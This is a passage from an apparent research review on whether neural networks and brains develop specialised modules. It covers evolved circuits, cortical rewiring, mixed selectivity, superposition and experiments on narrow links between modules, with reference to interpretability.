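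Each circuit consists of NAND gates, which output 0 if both their inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The circuit's genome is a string of bits that records which gate feeds which. The program starts with random genomes, tests each circuit on every possible combination of inputs, and scores it by the share of correct answers, with no reward for modularity. It then favours the high scorers, mutates their genomes and repeats the process.

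The goals are questions about the inputs. With four inputs $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$, two possible goals are

$$G_1 = (x \oplus y)\ \text{OR}\ (z \oplus w) \qquad G_2 = (x \oplus y)\ \text{AND}\ (z \oplus w)$$

where $x \oplus y$ is true if exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1. Both goals contain the same two subgoals and differ only in how they combine them. An engineer would probably build one group of gates for each subgoal and a few more gates to combine the results.

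Kashtan and Alon found that circuits evolved under a fixed goal were non-modular, even though the goal divided neatly into parts. When they switched repeatedly between goals with shared subgoals, modular circuits evolved, with groups of gates that matched the subgoals.

They found the same result in small neural networks whose input was a grid four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns could appear on the left half, the right half or both. Networks that always had to detect whether both halves contained a pattern did not form separate modules. Other networks alternated between that task and detecting whether at least one half contained a pattern. These developed one module for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers, and only the final part had to change when the task did.

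*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) explains why evolution toward a fixed goal tends to produce non-modular structures. Non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually score better. Even if a simulation starts with a modular design, so many possible mutations add a link between modules that one of them almost always improves the score. These links accumulate, and the modules gradually merge.

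Changing goals give modular designs an advantage that can outweigh this. The two logic goals above disagree on 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a perfect circuit for $G_1$ drops to 50% accuracy when the goal becomes $G_2$. A modular circuit can compute each subgoal with four NAND gates. When the goal changes, those eight gates can stay the same, and evolution only has to replace the three gates that compute OR with two that compute AND. In a tangled circuit, one gate may contribute to both subgoals and to combining them, so a mutation that corrects some answers is likely to spoil others. If the goals change often enough, tangled circuits don't have time to recover between switches, and modular circuits leave more copies.

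These experiments support only a qualified version of the view. The fixed goal also had separable subtasks, but it did not produce modules. The result may also be fragile. A group of AI safety researchers tried to repeat the neural-network experiment and got non-modular networks under both fixed and changing goals, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. Their procedure differed from the original in some details, and they had not tried to repeat the logic-circuit experiment. They suspected that switching endlessly between the same two goals can favour a non-modular network that is a few mutations away from solving either. To prevent this, they proposed drawing each new goal from a large set with the same subgoals and never reusing one.

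Dobs's network had a fixed goal in this sense, because it learned faces and objects as one large task, but it still developed specialised units. This is compatible with Kashtan and Alon's result because they measured structural modularity, while Dobs found functional specialisation, which doesn't require sparse connections between the specialised units and the rest of the network.

### Visual signals in the auditory cortex

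Experimenters can't choose a brain's tasks as freely as a simulation's, but they can change the input a brain region receives. Cannell relies heavily on experiments in which Sur and colleagues redirected visual signals in ferrets. Makin and Krakauer (2023) review this work in detail in *Against cortical reorganisation* but interpret it very differently.

The surgery redirected the fibres only as far as a relay that normally carries sound signals to the auditory cortex. In the adult animals, the new input had caused patches of auditory cortex to respond to lines at particular angles and form a map like the one in normal visual cortex. It had also made connections within the auditory cortex resemble those of visual cortex, although the surgery hadn't touched them.

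In a later experiment, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to light and sound. Damaging the normal visual pathway had no significant effect on how well they detected light. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex severely impaired their detection of light but not of sound. This result is good evidence that the animals were using their auditory cortex to see.

Makin and Krakauer accept the findings but deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. By their definition, a region has reorganised only if it receives a new input and performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal animal, and both changes matter for behaviour. They argue that the ferrets only had to notice a light, which doesn't require a map of line angles. Detecting a signal is a general operation that auditory cortex performs anyway. Sur's team had itself suggested that all primary sensory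 areas process their inputs in much the same way. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, whose internal structure is less like that of visual cortex.

Their criticism undermines the strongest form of the universal-learner view, in which any patch of cortex can learn any job, but it is largely compatible with a weaker form. If visual and auditory cortex start out with similar circuitry, the differences between them must come largely from their inputs, as Cannell claims.

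### Visual cortex in people born blind

People born blind provide a more natural test, because their visual cortex never receives its usual signals. Several studies have found activity there when blind people read braille or listen to complex sounds, and others have linked visual cortex activity to performance in language, arithmetic and memory tasks. Cannell adds that some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and that brain scans show them using visual cortex to process them.

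Activity alone doesn't show that a region has a new function. Makin and Krakauer suggest that everyone's visual cortex may receive weak signals about touch and sound, and that these grow stronger when visual signals are missing. To show that the activity matters, researchers have to disrupt it. When one group aimed magnetic pulses at the back of the head, blind readers made twice as many errors in braille as when the pulses went into the air.

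Makin and Krakauer question this experiment. Pulses over the visual cortex disrupted braille reading more than pulses over the area that handles touch from the reading hand, although that area should matter at least as much if the task is to feel dots. Repeated pulses also affect regions beyond the one under the coil. In another study, pulses over the visual cortex impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the braille errors may not have been errors of touch. Later research has found most of the unusual activity in higher visual areas, some of which may respond to several senses in sighted people too.

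Makin and Krakauer argue one side of a dispute, and they chose their examples to support it. But if they are right, blindness changes how strongly an area of cortex responds to inputs it already had, which is a much smaller change than freely reassigning the area to a new function.

### Why takeover is partial and places are predictable

Makin and Krakauer report that most children who have a stroke between the middle of pregnancy and the first month after birth develop lifelong disabilities. If cortex were fully general, a baby's brain should be able to move functions out of the damaged region. Language is a partial exception. Some children with damage to the left hemisphere acquire normal language, with activity in the matching areas on the right. But those areas also respond to language in healthy people, and early damage to the right hemisphere can impair language too. Language seems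 to move to the healthy tissue whose connections are most like those of the lost tissue, and that tissue already processed some language.

An experiment on mice shows how this can happen in single neurons. Each whisker has its own patch of cortex, but some neurons in neighbouring patches also respond to it. After researchers destroyed one whisker's patch, no additional neurons in the neighbouring patches began responding to that whisker. The neurons that already responded to it did so more strongly, but only when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, so that the mouse had to depend on that one. This result counts against the forum commenter's suggestion that stroke patients recover mainly because neurons near the damage move their connections unusually far.

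Another difficulty is explaining why specialised regions are in about the same place in virtually every normal person, as reported in the abstract of a University of Trento talk, *Functionally Specific Cortical Regions in Humans*. Cannell's appeal to geography works well for the first visual and auditory areas, where signals from the eyes and ears arrive, but it needs more detail to explain regions many steps from any sense organ.

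Reading is a good test case because people invented it only a few thousand years ago, too recently for evolution to have built a brain area for it. Yet in most literate people, a patch on the underside of the left temporal lobe responds especially to written words. Saygin, Kanwisher and colleagues (2016) predicted where this patch would form from the connections in children's brains before they could read, but could not predict it from their brain responses at that age.

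Learning to read therefore seems to make the patch specialise, as Kanwisher and Cannell would expect, while the wiring view better explains where the patch forms.

### What the task view predicts

If tasks alone can produce specialisation, ordinary densely wired networks should develop specialised units when they learn several sufficiently different tasks. They should not need bottlenecks or a wiring cost (a training penalty for connections).

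The view doesn't predict that specialised units will be next to each other or in the same positions in every training run. In a standard layer, swapping two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. If 50 of a layer's 1,000 units specialise in faces, there are about $10^{85}$ possible sets of 50, and nothing in the task or the wiring favours one over another. The layer in which specialisation appears may be more predictable, because the layers work in a fixed order.

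An experiment could test the task view against Helm-Burger's by varying tasks and wiring independently. Researchers would train one group of identical networks on faces and cars, and another on two kinds of car, then repeat the training with a brain-like compute graph. If the task view is right, faces and cars should produce much stronger double dissociations than two kinds of car, and changing the wiring should make little difference. The brain-like wiring might still help with localisation, which the task view leaves to chance.

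## The view that general learners keep functions spread out

Some people in AI doubt that a capable network will divide into specialised parts, as the wiring view and the task view both expect. They think flexible intelligence needs many interchangeable neurons or weights that can take on whatever work comes up, so dividing a network into modules beyond some point would make it less capable.

### The exchange about inscrutable matrices

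Much of the argument took place under *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 forum post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. The matrices are the enormous tables of weights that make up language models, and people worried about AI risk often complain that nobody can read them. 1a3orn replies that a much more readable alternative probably doesn't exist. Animals became more intelligent by adding more simple, similar units to their brains, and networks that also consist of many such units outperformed the vision and language systems that programmers built by hand. 1a3orn concedes that this isn't proof.

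1a3orn also thinks networks are hard to understand because of what they learn, and that their structure contributes little. A model trained on all human text has to represent anything people can write about, so any system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret at first. This is plausible, but structure still matters. A library contains the same knowledge whether or not its books are in order, but a particular book is much easier to find when they are.

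One commenter objected that interpretability research assumes people can translate a network into a more readable form, so they might as well build that form directly. The reply was that a readable equivalent can exist and still be nearly impossible to find by training. For example, many networks can be converted into decision trees (long chains of yes-or-no questions) that give identical answers, but learning such a tree from scratch might take longer than the sun will last. The same could be true of a modular equivalent of a dense network.

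The commenter who compared a neuron to a house in San Diego then argued for fixed modules joined by bottlenecks. Another participant agreed that modules are desirable and compatible with networks of simple units, but expected modules to have limits. The substantia nigra has existed for more than half a billion years, mostly in animals that weren't very clever. The cleverest animals have a lot of cortex, which the participant described as undifferentiated and easy to rewire. The participant vaguely recalled that clever birds have something similar and predicted, without checking, that clever octopuses do too.

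The first commenter replied that cortex is far less interchangeable than people suppose. In this account, humans became more intelligent because particular areas grew, mainly the prefrontal cortex and the areas for language and abstract reasoning connected to it. If this is right, the location of cortex matters more than the amount. The reply included the thought experiment about the infant with extra visual cortex and too little prefrontal cortex.

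Neither side cited evidence about evolution, and the existing evidence is mixed. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes "cortical uniformity", the idea, close to Cannell's, that the cortex has a fairly simple and consistent structure. It cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This suggests that much of the detailed structure produced by evolution is outside the cortex. But the density of neurons appears to have been fairly even across the cortex of early primates. It became more varied when monkeys evolved, and more varied still in apes and humans, so at least among primates, the cleverer species don't have a more uniform cortex.

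The last objection was that artificial networks have fixed wiring too, yet a function can form almost anywhere in them. The first commenter did not answer this in the thread, but promised a post comparing how far a neuron's influence spreads in the brain and in a transformer.

Fixed wiring restricts a network only if it leaves out most connections. In a standard dense layer, each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, so training can build almost any arrangement by strengthening some connections and weakening others. Cannell estimates that a human neuron has about 1,000 connections on average, enough to reach one neuron in 100 million. The objection therefore refutes the claim that fixed wiring alone keeps functions in place, but wiring that is both fixed and very sparse might still do so.

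### Mixed selectivity

There is also a computational reason to expect functions to overlap. Medical Xpress (2024) recounts that in 2000 the neuroscientists Earl Miller and John Duncan had to defend the surprising result that about 30% of animals' prefrontal neurons seemed to take part in sorting images into categories. Sceptics who believed that each neuron had one job doubted that a brain would devote so many to a single task. Miller and Duncan suggested that the same neurons might also take part in many other tasks.

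A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables, such as a particular picture seen under a particular rule. Miller and Fusi (2013) explain its value with a matching problem. An animal sees picture A or B, then picture A′ or B′, and has to tell whether the two match. A matches A′, and B matches B′. Let $x$ be 1 if the first picture is A and 0 if it is B, and let $y$ be 1 if the second is A′ and 0 if it is B′. The pictures fail to match when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1, that is, when their exclusive-or is 1.

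Suppose one specialised unit carries $x$, another carries $y$, and a readout unit adds them up with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The readout should be active only for a mismatch, meaning only then should its sum exceed a threshold $\theta$. This requires

$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The two middle conditions make $w_1 + w_2$ greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $w_1 + w_2$ is also greater than $\theta$. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

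Now add a mixed unit $z$ that is active only when the pictures are A and A′. The readout can compute $x + y - 2z$ with a threshold of 0.5:

| First picture | Second picture | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | $x + y - 2z$ | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | match |
| A | B′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | mismatch |
| B | A′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | mismatch |
| A | A′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | match |

The mixing has to be non-linear. A unit that computed $x + y$ would not help, because the readout can already do that addition.

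Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) describe the same problem geometrically. With two specialised units, the four situations are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The mixed unit adds a third dimension and lifts one corner out of the plane, turning the square into a tetrahedron. A flat surface can then separate any set of corners from the rest. Of the 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four situations, the readout can learn 14 from the square and all 16 from the tetrahedron.

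The advantage grows quickly with the number of situations. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Earl Miller, Stefano Fusi and others analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order, and the researchers tested their memory in one of two ways. The combinations of objects and test gave 24 situations, and so 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible yes-or-no assignments. The researchers added extra neurons derived from the recorded ones, and estimated that a linear readout could learn essentially all of these assignments. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable provided fewer than eight dimensions, which by the same formula corresponds to fewer than 2^8, or 256, assignments.

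The team then altered the data so that no neuron's average response differed between the two kinds of test. A readout of the whole population could still identify the kind of test later in the trial. Someone who looked only at each neuron's average response would have concluded that none carried this information. The number of dimensions also fell when monkeys recalled the objects incorrectly, which suggests that the brain uses the mixing, although this is only a correlation.

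Mixed selectivity doesn't have to be learned. *Reservoir computing* is a method that leaves a network's internal connections random and trains only the readout. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in such a network had mixed selectivity. Finding mixed selectivity in the brain is therefore weak evidence that learning favours it.

The prefrontal cortex contains specialised neurons as well as mixed ones. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, animals judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal neurons responded to combinations of number and decision, and others to number alone or decision alone. Activity at first mixed several variables, but the neurons encoded the final decision in a much simpler form, which was the same for different numbers and carried over to new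 pairs. Mixing helps a readout learn arbitrary rules, while a simple, separate signal is better for applying one rule to new cases.

Units that mix signals can coexist with specialised modules. In the matching problem, one module could identify the first picture and another the second, and each would only have to send a single value to a third module containing the mixed unit, so even a very narrow link would be enough. A mixed prefrontal cortex is likewise compatible with a specialised face area elsewhere. The need for mixing limits modularity more when nobody knows in advance which variables a task will combine. If a designer has left out the link between two modules, no unit can mix their signals directly, and the network has to find a longer route or fail. A general-purpose system will probably meet many combinations its designer didn't foresee, so it needs at least one part that receives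 signals of nearly every kind.

### Superposition

One commenter on 1a3orn's post accepted its main thesis but thought 1a3orn had judged the structure of networks too favourably, and gave superposition as an example of what makes networks hard to read. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this word to mean that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, and the number of dimensions is at most the number of units. The extra features fit because every feature corresponds to a direction, or pattern of activity across units, and directions can overlap.

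The team trained a very small network to store five features in two units and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

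To see how this works, suppose that the five features are topics in a text and that their directions are 72 degrees apart. The activity of each unit, which can be negative, is then:

| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Invoices | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Rain | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Violins | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Portugal | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The cat detector in the next layer takes its input from unit 1. A text about cats gives an input of 1.00, and one about invoices or Portugal gives 0.31. If the detector subtracts 0.31 and turns negative results into zero, it responds only to cats. The other four detectors work the same way along their own directions.

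The system fails when topics coincide. An invoice from Portugal produces 0.62 in unit 1 and zero in unit 2, the same values as a text that is weakly about cats. The cat detector responds, and the detectors for invoices and Portugal don't. If each topic independently appears in 1% of texts, two or more coincide in only about one text in 1,000, so the network can represent three extra features with few errors. If each appeared in half of all texts, two or more would coincide in about 81% of them, and the arrangement would be useless.

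No ordinary concept describes unit 1, whose activity rises strongly for cats, rises slightly for invoices and Portugal, and falls for rain and violins. Disabling the unit would erase the signal for cats and distort the other four, so ablation wouldn't give a clean dissociation either. A researcher who knew the five directions could read the topics easily, which is why some researchers look for modules in directions of activity instead of single units.

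Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a trained one-layer transformer. The model has 4,096 possible tokens but passes information between its parts as a list of only 256 numbers. The researchers calculated each token's direct effect on the prediction of every other token. The strongest direct link from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows it in the training text. This link is not useful and exists only because thousands of connections have to share the 256 numbers.

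Most of the calculated connections had very little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's average prediction error by only 0.01 nats (a unit of information), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the connections that helped still outnumbered the original model's weights.

This is a problem for Helm-Burger's proposal as well as for ordinary transformers. A bottleneck forces many features through few units, which is what produces superposition. If 100 units link two modules that need to share 1,000 rarely present features, training will probably make those features overlap. The modules could still specialise, but the link between them might be the hardest part to read, even though it seems the easiest place to install a monitor.

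Superposition also gives a reason to doubt that different tasks lead to separate parts. Overlapping features cause errors only when they are present together, so if faces and cars never appear in the same picture, their features can share units with almost no errors. They may still not share units, because superposition is compatible with modules that each store their own features in overlapping form. The amount of overlap can also vary. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in small models with 1,000 possible features, changing the weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) changed how many features the models stored.

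### Sutton's argument from computing power

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a historical reason to doubt any design based on how people think minds work. Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it eventually perform better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

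Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to build in, and that designers should provide only methods, chiefly search and learning, that can discover those contents. According to Asterisk, many people in AI had accepted this by about 2020, as transformers, whose design draws little on the brain, kept improving with more data and computing power.

One objection is that the winning systems also have built-in structure. Sutton notes that vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A dense layer that turned one picture of 100 by 100 pixels into another would need 100 million weights, while a convolution that looks at a three-by-three patch needs nine. The designer has assumed that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Attention in a transformer is also a designed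 route for information. The network selects which tokens to copy from, but the designer fixes how the copying works.

These structures don't specify what the network should look for, and they use computing power well, so they fit Sutton's advice better than a hand-built edge detector. Brain-like wiring could follow that advice or go against it. A compute graph that only limits how much modules can exchange leaves the contents to learning. One with a module reserved for planning assumes that planning is a separate activity with known inputs and outputs, which is much closer to what Sutton warns against. This is a problem for the proposal, because the second kind of assumption is also what would put a function in a known place.

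Sutton's evidence is a set of historical cases, so it can't show whether a particular design will fail, but it does show why a test at one size isn't enough. Built-in knowledge usually looks good in small systems, and a brain-like network that matched a transformer when both were trained with little compute might fall behind when both were trained with more. Researchers would have to train both designs with several amounts of compute and see whether the brain-like network falls behind as compute increases. Even if it does, someone who cares more about inspecting a network than about getting the best performance might still prefer it.

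## Do narrow links make modules divide the work?

According to the wiring view, a narrow link makes it hard for two modules to split a calculation, so training should keep each calculation inside one module. Béna and Goodman tested this prediction most directly, using networks with two modules.

### A task that needs one bit

Each module in these networks receives one digit and needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether that module's digit is odd. Béna and Goodman ran each network for two to five time steps and usually showed it the same pictures at every step. They varied the number of connections in each direction between the modules from one to the maximum of 625 for modules of 25 units.

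They measured specialisation using the retrained output layer, the correlation of activity, and a third test. For this test, they trained one new output layer to name the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and recorded how much accuracy fell for each digit. All three scores rose steeply only when almost no connections were left.

Béna and Goodman's 2021 version of the experiment gives rough thresholds. It used modules of 100 units, with 10,000 possible connections in each direction, and a weight-mask score instead of ablation.

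| Connections in each direction | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,800 | 0.35 | little or none |
| about 1,100 | 0.40 | the weight-mask score starts to rise substantially |
| 100 | 0.49 | the retraining and correlation scores start to rise |
| 1 | just under 0.50 | highest on all three |

The training program for these networks also switched off any connection whose weight fell to zero and tried another at a random position. The low scores are therefore unlikely to come from a few connections stuck in useless positions.

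The amount of information in a digit helps to explain why the link had to be so thin. A digit has ten possible values, so identifying it takes about 3.3 bits. To keep the modules specialised, the link had to carry the one bit that the task requires, but not the remaining 2.3 bits that would let the other module identify the digit too. A hundred connections are far too many for that. Placed at random, they would connect about 63 of the 100 units to the other module, and 63 values can easily carry 3.3 bits.

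This makes the experiment a hard test of the proposal. Suppose one module handled video and another speech. They might need to exchange only a short message to cooperate, but thousands of values to do each other's work. A link between those two sizes could keep them specialised, so larger tasks may not need such extreme sparsity.

The same reasoning applies to the cortex, where an axon carries one signal to many neurons and so corresponds to a sending unit rather than to a single connection. With one axon for every 7,000 neurons, a typical link between areas is thinner, relative to the areas it joins, than any link in these experiments. But its roughly 6,200 axons could carry far more than 3.3 bits. Whether the link is narrow enough to make the areas specialise depends on how much information they would have to exchange to do each other's work, which can't be worked out from the number of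 axons.

Thinner links also lowered the networks' accuracy, though it always stayed above chance. Part of this drop may come from having fewer weights to train.

### Inputs, outputs and timing

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs. Specialisation was much weaker when both modules received both digits than when each received one. It was stronger when they replaced the digits with handwritten letters and drew each module's letters from a different set, so that learning to read one set helped less with the other.

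The way the network produced its answer also affected the specialisation scores. In the basic design, each module has its own output layer, and the network gives the answer of whichever module is more certain. One module often took over the decisions, which required it to identify both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that when one module decides and the other supplies it with information, the two are arguably still specialised, but the scores don't measure this. The scores were higher when both modules fed a single output layer, and when a bottleneck of five units separated the modules from the output.

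Specialisation also changed from one time step to the next. With many connections, it fell sharply as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. When the pictures contained fresh noise at every step, it kept falling, presumably because each exchange brought new information. In another version, the digits appeared at random moments. When one digit appeared first, the other digit's module also began to respond to it, then switched to its own digit once that appeared. This makes modules harder to monitor, because what a module's activity represents can change during a single task.

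Béna concludes in his thesis that dividing a network into modules leads to specialisation only when resources are scarce and the environment is separable, meaning that the problem breaks down into largely independent parts.

### Why a module may learn its neighbour's job

The argument for narrow links covers the case where two modules split one calculation between them. It leaves out the possibility that each module learns both jobs in full.

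Suppose that two modules receive the same picture, and the network has to answer two unrelated questions about it. Each question takes ten units that exchange their values at every step, and the output layer can read every unit. The work could be arranged in three ways:

- In a divided network, each module answers one question.
- In a duplicated network, each module answers both.
- In a mixed network, each module contains five of the ten units for each question.

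Which of these work depends on the size of the modules and the width of the link:

| | Wide link | Narrow link |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units per module | divided, duplicated or mixed | divided or duplicated |
| 10 units per module | divided or mixed | divided only |

With 20 units per module, each module has room to do both jobs, so duplicating the work doesn't hurt performance. It may even help, because if the modules make different errors, averaging their answers will cancel some of those errors. A narrow link doesn't prevent this duplication, since the two copies can work without exchanging information.

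With ten units per module, duplication is impossible, but a wide link still allows the mixed arrangement, in which each module needs ten values from the other at every step, five for each question. If the link can carry only one value, the mixed arrangement fails too, and the network has to divide the work. Specialisation is therefore certain only when capacity is scarce and the link is narrow.

Béna and Goodman's results fit this account. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and specialisation appeared when a single module became too small to recognise both. When each module received only one digit, it could get information about the other digit only through the link, and the number of connections mattered most.

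A large language model could fit either row of the table. Its billions of weights suggest plenty of room for duplication. But if it stores many more features than it has units, as the work on superposition suggests, capacity is scarce even at that size. Making a model larger might also move it from the lower row to the upper one, so a design whose modules specialise in a small test could stop producing specialised modules at a larger scale.

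### When two tasks share a variable

Scarcity can also produce a division of work that doesn't match the tasks. Suppose a network watches someone throw a ball and has to predict where and when it will land. Both predictions depend on the ball's speed and angle. Estimating these takes eight units, and each prediction takes four more.

A single module could do the whole task with 16 units. Two modules that exchange nothing need 12 each, or 24 in total, because each has to estimate the speed and angle. A link that carries just those two values brings the total back to 16. If each module has only eight units, the obvious arrangement puts the estimate in one module and both predictions in the other.

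These modules do completely different work, but ablating either one ruins both predictions, so a test for double dissociation would find no specialisation. A safety researcher might still be happy with the result, since an important quantity is in one place. But someone looking for a "where" module and a "when" module would not find them.

Béna and Goodman tested a simple form of dependence by varying how often the two digits matched. Specialisation disappeared when the digits were usually the same. This makes sense, because if they match 90% of the time, a module that recognises its own digit can predict the other nine times out of ten without receiving any information about it. A retrained output layer tested on such pairs would give the module a low specialisation score even if the module only recognised its own digit. Some of the drop could therefore come from the measure rather than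 from a change in how the network works.

A network can also use a narrower link when its work is separable. In most animals, relatively few neurons carry commands from the brain to the circuits that control movement. Nande, Dubinkina and colleagues (2022), in *Bottlenecks, Modularity, and the Neural Control of Behavior*, modelled this with a simple layered network and looked for the smallest middle layer that still allowed nearly perfect learning. When the behavioural commands were more modular, the middle layer could be smaller and the network was more robust. However, the effects of activating neurons in the middle layer depended more on what the animal was already trying to do, which would make such a network harder to control. Because the researchers chose how modular the commands were, the model can't show whether a narrow link makes the work modular.

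### Modules with no link at all

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for a family of simple datasets, a module can fail to specialise even when no other module can send it information.

One of the datasets contains eight objects, each large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The input for each object consists of these three features, each written as +1 or −1, and a label unique to that object, in this case its position in a row. Some outputs depend only on the features, while others are unique to each object.

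Suppose one output depends only on colour. The network could use the colour feature, or it could memorise the right answer for each of the eight labels. Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but only the first works for an object whose label the network has never seen. Jarvis and colleagues call a network systematic if it uses only the features to compute outputs that depend only on features, and doesn't use the features to compute outputs that are unique to each object.

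Learning from features takes much less data than memorising by label, which requires all eight objects. Three objects are enough to determine how all three features affect the output, unless two of the objects are exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. An object and its opposite give a linear network the same information. Of the 56 possible sets of three objects, 32 contain no opposites, so a random set of three is enough 57% of the time. A random set of four is enough 91% of the time.

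The network in the proof is linear, which means that its units only add up weighted inputs and never turn negative sums into zero:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_2 W_1 \mathbf{x}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the output. A linear network can't do much, but mathematicians can calculate exactly how its weights change during training. Training strengthens any pattern in which inputs and outputs vary together. The colour output varies with the colour feature, but also with the labels of the red and blue objects, so a dense network learns to use both. With $n$ features and $k$ copies of the label, each of strength $r$, the equations imply that the feature's share of the final answer is

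$$\frac{2^n}{2^n + k r^2}$$

For the eight objects with one label of strength 1, this is 8/9. The remaining 1/9 comes from memorised labels.

Jarvis and colleagues then split the hidden units, which lie between input and output, into two modules with no connections between them. In one version, both modules received the whole input, but the first produced only the outputs that depend on features and the second produced only the outputs unique to each object. The feature's share in the first module was still 8/9, because that module still received the labels. The share became 1 only when the first module received only features and produced only the outputs that depend on them.

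The proof therefore requires the division between modules to match the division in the data perfectly, on both the input and the output side. Jarvis and colleagues illustrate this with a module meant to recognise red. If many of its training pictures contain a Ferrari logo, it will learn to rely on the logo as well.

The condition is strict partly because the definition of specialisation is strict. A network that takes 8/9 of its answer from the colour feature would usually get the colour right. With ten features, one label and all 1,024 combinations in the training data, the feature's share would be 1,024/1,025, and few people would call that a failure to specialise. The proof shows that some mixing is inevitable in these datasets, but not that there is always enough of it to matter.

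Splitting the network did matter in a more realistic test. Jarvis and colleagues joined three handwritten digits into a picture of a number from 0 to 999 and trained non-linear vision networks to label it in two ways. Thirty outputs identified the three digits separately, and another 1,000 each stood for a whole number. In a dense network, errors on the separate digits couldn't disappear until the network had largely learned the whole numbers. A split network had two parallel sets of layers, each half as wide and connected to one kind of label. Its digit outputs learned without this delay, and they were the only outputs that worked well on new pictures.

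This is good evidence that the right separation helps. But the experimenters decided which module would handle which label, so the division of work didn't have to emerge during training. A designer can choose the division for digits and whole numbers, but nobody has a list of the subtasks of a general-purpose system, and narrowing the links between modules doesn't provide one.

### Penalising shared information

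Designers can also use training to encourage modules to divide the work. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) penalises connections, a form of wiring cost, while *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* makes modules compete for inputs. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) took a more direct approach, penalising two groups of units for carrying the same information.

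The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one group's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's. The groups share one bit if both represent only the same yes-or-no fact and each answer is equally likely, and zero bits if they represent two unrelated facts.

To estimate it, a second network receives pairs of activity patterns, one from each group. Some pairs come from the same moment, and others are shuffled. The second network learns to give the genuine pairs higher scores, which is possible only if the groups share information. The main network then trains to reduce

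$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}} L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_I \hat{I}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task, $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a penalty on large weights, $\hat{I}$ is the estimated shared information, and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties. The second network takes 20 training steps for each step of the main one, so that its estimate keeps up.

In one task, networks of 40 units had to remember two independent on-off settings, which brief pulses could change. Networks learned the task in all 20 runs, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, each group usually followed one of the settings. The separation between the groups averaged 0.623 with the penalty and 0.072 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

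However, in 10 of the 20 runs with the penalty, the wiring formed no clear modules. In one typical case, a single group did almost all the work and the other produced mostly noise. Noise carries no information about the other group, so the network satisfied the penalty without dividing the work.

The other task was to separate two mixed signals, generated by the Lorenz and Rössler equations, which are standard examples of chaos. Tomoda and colleagues measured output separation, which is 0 if both groups contribute equally to both recovered signals and 1 if each group contributes to only one. It averaged 0.173 with the penalty and 0.021 without, so the penalty increased separation but left it far from complete. If the two groups are equally specialised, 0.173 means that about 59% of a group's output weight goes to its main signal, compared with 51% without the penalty.

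The units' activity split into groups more clearly than their wiring did. When an algorithm sorted the units using only the correlations in their activity, its groups closely matched the two that the experimenters had chosen, with an agreement score of 0.926 out of 1. Without the penalty, the score was 0.018.

Functional modularity also developed before structural modularity. In the ten memory-task runs in which the wiring formed modules, functional modularity rose quickly during the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while structural modularity increased more gradually. The order was the same in the signal task.

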